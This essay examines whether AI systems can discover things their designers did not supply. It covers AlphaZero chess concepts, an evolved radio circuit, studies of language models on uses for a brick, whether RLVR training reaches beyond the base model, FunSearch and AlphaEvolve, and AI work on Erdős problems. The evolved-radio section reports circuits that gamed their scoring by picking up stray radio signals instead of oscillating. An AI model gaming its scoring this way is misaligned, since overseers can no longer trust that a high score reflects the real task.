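In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had explored, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger along the preferred one. Each pattern, written as a list of numbers v, was a candidate concept.

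They then discarded candidates that failed either of two tests. The first was whether the concept could be taught. The researchers chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Choosing a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

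The other test was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the candidate:

novelty of v = (error when rebuilding v from k human-game patterns) − (error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game patterns)

A concept passed only if this was positive for every k the researchers tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. They also concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts it had learned late in training.

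A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. It doesn't prove that no player ever had the idea, since a player may know it but rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues admit that a new chess concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

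| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error would imply. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. The researchers raise this possibility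 themselves and call the study a proof of concept.

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

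Schut and colleagues agree that players already knew the elements AlphaZero combined here, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they consider the combination new. If combining known elements doesn't count as having a new idea, it's hard to see how any grandmaster has ever had one about chess, because every plan consists of legal moves. A better objection is that people supplied the rules and the aim of winning, so AlphaZero found its new concepts within a frame that people had fixed.

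More recent work shows how hard it is to identify non-human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers, where they describe the representations as "alien". This drop doesn't establish that the deeper layers contain non-human concepts, because they might contain the human ones in a form that the researchers' method couldn't read. Schut and colleagues' results are more informative because somebody could learn the concept and use it on new positions.

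### The radio that should have been an oscillator

The evolved radio, which Boden cited against the claim that a machine can't acquire a new sense, involves a physical device as well as a program. Bird and Layzell's original account, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, shows more clearly what the designers specified.

Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by setting electronic switches. He used a genetic algorithm to search for switch settings that produced a steady oscillation of 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. The computer tried each circuit on the real board and scored it. Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even if it was only noise.

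Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, and the signals were stable enough to pass the test, which lasted two thousandths of a second. Copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with very high resistance, which made the circuit so sensitive that moving a hand towards it raised the output voltage.

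(Boden says the radio also depended on a soldering iron and on the order of the switches, but Bird and Layzell report this about some of the working oscillators.)

Layzell had specified the set of possible switch settings, and every radio was one of those settings, so the search never left that set. But he hadn't specified an aerial or a radio receiver, and he hadn't described the board's tracks as something that could act as an aerial. The effect of a switch setting depended on the physics of the whole room, which nobody had written down. Even a simulation that included the stray electrical effects the researchers expected couldn't reproduce the working oscillators.

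The radio counts against the claim that machines can't find uses their designers didn't foresee, even though the circuits exploited a loophole in the scoring and would presumably have failed in a room without computers. Whether the designers welcome a use is irrelevant to that claim. Roli and colleagues' example of plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork also exploits properties that the cork's makers didn't have in mind.

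Bird and Layzell themselves support a better reply, that the result depended on the physical board and no simulation could have produced it. Like Pattee and Cariani, they say that the programmer of a simulation decides in advance what it can sense. Only a few such devices exist. Bird and Layzell knew of just one earlier example, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed currents through a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew and dissolved. Although no part of the device had started out as a sound sensor, he trained it in about half a day to tell a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100 by giving it more current when it did well. Work on robot sensors has usually been less adventurous, and according to *Metasensor* (2024), it often means choosing a combination from the designer's library.

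The radio counts against the idea that a program can't find a new kind of sensor at all, though it is no evidence that a program in a closed, simulated world can find one. The genetic algorithm was an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, and it needed only a connection to something physical and a score. Roli and colleagues could reply that the program never knew it had built a radio. That is true, but a bacterium that comes to use a new food doesn't know what it has found either, and they count that as discovering an affordance.

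### Unusual uses for a brick

Roli and colleagues use the example of a screwdriver to argue that nobody can list an object's uses in advance. This argument is unusually easy to turn into an experiment. Since 1960, psychologists have given people the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for as many unusual uses as possible for an everyday object, often a brick. Researchers have now given it to many language models.

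Most studies score originality, either with human raters or with a program that imitates them. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reproduces a typical five-point scale from Stevenson and colleagues. Reading a book scores 1 because that is its normal use. Using it as a weight scores 2, as a plate 3, and as a roof tile 5.

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews comparisons on this and similar tests, and finds that people did better in some and models in others. The results may conflict partly because "better than people" can mean better than the average person or better than the most creative people. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models in early 2025. On average, every model beat the average person on the uses task, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the top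 10% by human standards. If their answers had been distributed like people's, roughly 10% would have. The same model with the same prompt could give anything from a below-average answer to an original one.

Those models are now several generations old. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used the newer but small GPT-5-mini. They measured how far each answer was from the clusters that most answers fall into, not only how original it seemed. For a brick, many answers involve building something or weighing something down. Grinding the brick up to make a dye is far from both clusters, and stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga falls between clusters.

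They compared 481 sets of human answers about bricks and knives with 481 sets from the model. The human answers were much more spread out, by about 1.3 standardised units. To check that this wasn't a quirk of one model, they also compared answers about the brick from 240 people and 66 models. The gap was slightly larger, at 1.5.

Human answers in the areas that GPT-5-mini rarely covered were about as original as the other human answers, according to both the raters and the scoring program. When the researchers used all 66 models to define the neglected areas, the human answers there were somewhat more original.

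This helps explain why models can get high scores and still seem repetitive. Someone who scores one answer at a time can't see that the model gives nearly the same answer every time. People's answers that were further from the usual clusters got higher originality scores from the program. For GPT-5-mini's answers about bricks and knives, the relationship was slightly negative.

These results refute the literal claim about designers, since the engineers who build a language model don't enter a list of uses for bricks. They also give the objection some support, because 66 models together produced a narrower range of answers than a few hundred people. But the comparison measures what models tend to say when asked, which may be narrower than what they are able to say. Training rewards probable and agreeable answers, and the usual method of generating text drops unlikely words, so the narrow range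 could come from how people train and run the models rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent.

### Knowing which part does the work

The uses task has a weakness as a test of Roli and colleagues' argument, because a model gets credit for an inventive use of a brick even if a brick couldn't do it. In the coconut example, by contrast, the difficulty was noticing that the engine block has hard corners and that a hard corner can break a shell.

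*CreativityBench* (2026) comes closer to this. It gives language models a problem and a collection of objects, and tests whether they can explain which object would solve the problem and how. The ten models in the study often chose a plausible object but did much worse at identifying the right part, what that part could do and the physical mechanism involved. Gains from using larger models soon levelled off, and asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little.

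This result is fair evidence that current models are poor at finding affordances, but weaker evidence that programs can't find them. Roli and colleagues' argument implies a barrier, which would explain complete failure better than partial success, and the models in the study partly succeeded. A critic could reply that the models' plausible choices came from familiar descriptions of objects and not from any grasp of physics.

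*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) raises this worry about text-only tests, because a model can produce a solution that sounds right but would fail in practice. In the paper's own test, models see a picture of a scene and have to repurpose something in it, for example by using the jagged edge of a key to cut the tape on a box. The model must at least find the useful part in the picture, but the test doesn't involve physically trying the solution.

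### Were the answers in the training text?

The most serious objection to all the tests with language models is that the training text may have contained the answers. Psychologists have been asking people what a brick can be used for for over 60 years, and many of the answers have presumably been written down. If a model has read that a brick can hold a door open, it can give that answer from memory, so the answer isn't evidence that it can discover new uses.

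There is some reason to suspect copying. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much of a text consists of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. In creative and explanatory writing, the median was zero for human texts and as high as 7.5% for some models. But this method doesn't help with the uses task, because an answer like "Use it as a doorstop" has only 20 characters, and a model can take an idea from its training text without copying the words.

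Comparing meanings would be better. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures how close a model's output is in meaning to passages in its training text. The paper comes with a searchable index of that text, so others can look for similar passages. But it warns that the scores don't identify memorised content. Two sentences about bricks can also be close in meaning without describing the same use. Neither Haase and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues report checking individual uses against the models' training text, so their studies can't establish that any particular use was new to everyone.

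Researchers could avoid most of the problem by making a new object with an odd shape and an unusual mix of materials. They could give a model the object's measurements and properties and ask how to solve a practical problem with it. Nobody would have written about the object, and the researchers could test the model's answer. A model might still borrow from familiar objects with similar properties, as the person with the leaking ceiling borrows from experience with corks. People would have to take the same test, because researchers don't check whether human volunteers have already read about uses for bricks.

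## Whether training and search reach beyond the starting model

A language model may be able to produce an answer that isn't in its training text even before it is trained to solve problems. Engineers usually train these models in two stages. First the model learns to predict large amounts of text, which makes it a base model. Then it practises on tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For mathematics and programming, the second stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer or runs each piece of code. If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, supporters of the design-space objection can say that training just selects from what the base model could already produce.

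### Counting successes over many attempts

A single attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may succeed on the tenth try after failing nine times. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A problem that is rarely solved in one try may therefore be easy with 256 tries and a way of recognising the right answer.

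Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version did. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

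A model can guess a numerical answer correctly, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In one set, 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

They conclude that the abilities of RLVR-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". But they also tested distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, and the distilled model beat its base model at every k they report. The two models have the same architecture, so that architecture could already represent a better problem-solver, which RLVR had failed to find. The RLVR result is therefore evidence about what training reaches, but not evidence of a limit on the hypothesis space.

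### Why the curves cross

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes a model mathematically as choosing among strategies that work for different problems. In an idealised version of RLVR, training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that depends on the reward it receives, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose strategy A solves 80 of 100 problems and strategy B solves the other 20. The base model picks each strategy half the time, so its pass@1 is 50%. Training rewards A more often, until the model picks A 99% of the time.

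| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 79% |
| pass@64 | 100% | 89% |
| pass@1,000 | 100% | 100% |

(The figures are rounded.) After 64 attempts, the trained model often hasn't tried B, so it misses about half of B's problems. After 1,000 attempts, it has almost certainly tried both strategies. Training has made B rare but hasn't removed it. If a strategy's probability starts at zero, though, multiplying it leaves it at zero.

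*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated in problems the base model rarely solves. On such problems, training often has no correct solution to reward. In one set of experiments, for example, Yue and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each problem per round. If each solution has a 1% chance of being correct, all eight fail about 92% of the time. The 2026 paper proposes holding the model close to the base model on these problems and training normally on the rest. In a study with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary training lost. Some of the narrowing is therefore a fault in the usual procedure, although preserving the base model's rare solutions is not the same as going beyond them.

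### Later results on both sides

Other researchers have since reported the same crossing of the curves, sometimes on little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls the answer "decisive", but the drop in pass@64 may come from a single problem, since solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give those scores.

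The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were greatest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, long training either barely improved pass@k at large k or reduced it.

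This disagrees with Yue and colleagues less than it seems to, because they left open whether longer training would eventually overtake the base model. A model that fails 256 times in a row might still have a success rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would fail every attempt roughly one time in thirteen. To show that the starting model couldn't solve a problem, one would have to specify how many attempts it gets.

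*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further than *ProRL* in its title, which adds "beyond the base model". A curriculum gives the learner problems in a helpful order, which could help it learn problems it almost never solves at first. For example, if a base model gets each step of a five-step problem right 5% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 3.2 million attempts, so ordinary RLVR would practically never have a success to reward. If it practises the steps separately until it gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. Training would then have strengthened only what the base model could already do, but the model would regularly produce a solution that nobody would have found by sampling the base model.

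### What could be outside a language model?

Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even picking words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. So would any standard language model, because at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Every text that fits in its context window therefore has a probability above zero too (rounding aside), so strictly speaking, training can't produce an answer outside the base model's range.

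The claim that RLVR stays within the base model therefore needs a threshold. For instance, a solution could count as within reach if 1,024 attempts give at least an even chance of finding it, which requires a success rate of about one in 1,500 per attempt. A much lower threshold would put everything within reach. The settings used to generate text also affect what is within reach. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 95%. Many texts then have a probability of exactly zero, but anyone can change the setting.

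AlphaZero shows why we need a threshold for how likely success must be before we say a model already has an ability. Before training, AlphaZero played more or less at random, and random play would eventually produce every game it went on to win. That doesn't mean self-play only sharpened an ability it already had. Yue and colleagues mention Go as a game in which reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. They suspect that RLVR does worse because the space of possible texts is so vast, or because models interact too little with an environment.

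An objector can fairly cite this research against the claim that RLVR alone, as people mostly practised it in 2025, takes a model beyond what its starting model could do. The research doesn't support Roli and colleagues' argument, which requires a limit on every program. A learning theorist would say the whole dispute is about statistical and optimisation error.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Search can get more out of a model without changing its weights. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this, FunSearch. The model writes short programs, a scorer runs them, and the best ones go back into the model's prompt for the next round.

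Their main example is the problem of finding large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line (lines can wrap round the edges of the grid). In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points and nobody knows the maximum. The largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

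People chose the problem and wrote the scorer, which checked each set and counted its points. They also wrote the skeleton of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, can revise much longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two components, a language model that varies the better programs and an evaluator that scores them, which the user typically provides. The margins by which these systems beat earlier results were usually small:

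| Problem | Earlier best | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a cap set in eight dimensions (FunSearch) | 496 | 512 |
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (AlphaEvolve) | 49 | 48 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (AlphaEvolve) | 592 | 593 |

The 49 in the second row comes from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. It multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Mathematicians had had decades to improve on it.

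A scorer can extend a model's reach without any training. In the five-step example, suppose the scorer can detect each correct step and the search keeps it. Each step then takes about 20 tries, so the whole solution takes about 100 instead of 3.2 million. This works only if the scorer can detect partial progress. With a problem like parity, where a nearly right answer scores no better than a wrong one, the search would be no better than guessing.

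People also do a good deal of work during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the search produced valid solutions. Researchers using FunSearch read a program it had written for a related problem and noticed a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then searched only for symmetric solutions and got a better result.

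Cao and Yang accordingly put both systems on the second-lowest of their four levels, which seems right. The systems found new answers within a setup that people supplied and kept fixing. Those answers still count against the view that a program's output contains only what its designers put in, since FunSearch's designers had no cap set of 512 points to put in. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system of the same kind matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Perhaps the success comes more from the search and the way people set up the problems than from any one company's model.

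### One model, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a game.

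An objector will credit the missing 37 points to the people who gave the player a better way of keeping track of the game, but the player still had to work out how each game worked. Cui and colleagues' theorems about memory suggest that better tracking could make a difference, so it would be a mistake to take the lower score as the limit of what the model can represent.

The games also complicate the idea that people always give a system its standard of success, because the designers decided what counts as winning but didn't tell the player. A player that works out someone else's goal hasn't set its own, so Cao and Yang could still say that the frame was fixed. Roli and colleagues would add that a game, like the Avida simulation, is a closed world.

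### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of whether an answer is new, if somebody checks the literature. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

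Bloom has since helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 problems that Bloom selected from 652 open ones because he thought them interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that a program can check the proof. The model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. (Epoch AI is the research organisation that runs the benchmark.) A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with bigger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more:

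| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each success on the three extra problems cost more than $300, so it would have exceeded the official budget anyway. Most of the remaining problems were attempted between two and five times each, without success. That is far too few attempts to conclude that the problems are out of reach, since five attempts at a problem with a 10% success rate will all fail more often than not. But trying each problem 256 times would be expensive. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total on its attempts.

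The score probably understates how well Astra can find proofs, because Astra also has to write them in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems when Bloom chose them, so the answers were new and no model could have read them. But the framework already existed, because Erdős had posed the problems, other people or their software had put them into Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean had written the checker.

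Roli and colleagues could call such a proof implicit in the axioms, but the same is true of every proof a person writes. Cao and Yang's reading, that Astra worked towards a fixed standard in a fixed language, is better. But a Lean proof can define new terms, and proving a theorem stated in existing terms can require new concepts, so a fixed checker doesn't prevent a model from inventing a concept. Mathematicians have to read the proofs to find out whether Astra did, and to satisfy Cao and Yang they would also have to find the concept useful elsewhere.

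The 3% figure was soon out of date as a measure of what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of them as solved by the end of October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. So about one problem in eleven led to published work. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

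Nobody knows yet how many of the results are right. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also corrected 14 of the remaining 719, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. At release, only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. It also reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks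 some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean can verify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted and that the written explanation matches the proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen later showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

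OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. The physicist Peter Woit replies in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof may be valid and still not solve that part of the problem.

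Who chose the problems matters more for the objection than the number of manuscripts, because a system that finds its own worthwhile questions supplies part of the frame. OpenAI says it posed the problems, which would make these results more answers to other people's questions. But some mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, and they suspected that the model had posed some itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked. Even if the model did pose some of the problems, it would still have people's standard of proof, and people at OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish.

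Anthropic's Claude provides a small and better-documented case. A team at Anthropic asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open for nearly 170 years. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude soon gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question. Anthropic says Claude produced a formally verifiable proof of its result, but doesn't expect the techniques to lead to the hypothesis itself. Researchers often replace a hopeless problem with a manageable one, and Claude did this without anyone telling it which problem to switch to. However, the new question was close to the old one and seems to have needed no new vocabulary.

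Mathematicians disagree about what the October results are worth. Alex Kontorovich wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In September, more than two dozen Fields medalists had complained in an open letter that the companies' approach could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. One of them, James Maynard, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof.

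This is close to Cao and Yang's view that an impressive answer needn't bring a new concept. However, people's inability to follow a proof is weak evidence that it contains no new ideas, since it might contain several that are badly explained. Mathematicians could check by looking for a technique in one of the proofs and trying it on a problem the model never saw, much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

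A critical rationalist will ask how much of the knowledge came from people. This is unsettled for Navier–Stokes, because human mathematicians were closing in on a solution and two of them alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies. The larger release is harder to attribute to people in this way, since it covers hundreds of problems in most areas of mathematics. Still, OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the claim of a single agent answering a single prompt should be treated as unverified until others can repeat it.

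### Research without an automatic checker

Mathematics suits this sort of system unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not and a program can often check it. Most research has no such verifier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on machine learning research, where results are harder to check. They gave the agents research questions from two papers that hadn't yet appeared, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors then judged the results.

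The agents did all the engineering, which alone would have been remarkable a few years earlier. But the authors rejected the research in both cases. A second run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, had a similar result.

Here people posed the question and judged the answers, and the agents produced neither a new frame nor an acceptable answer in the old one. Cao and Yang can point out that the agents failed where nobody could write a program to test for success. Deutsch could say that systems trained to meet testable objectives were never going to produce good research. A learning theorist would answer that rewards for research judgement are far fewer and vaguer than those from a proof checker, so training should be expected to develop it later, if at all.

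Two papers are too few to decide between these readings, and both sets of agents were older than GPT-6 Astra. The judges were the authors, who knew the questions better than anyone but had already answered them in their own way, so they might have mistaken a good answer of a different kind for a wrong one.
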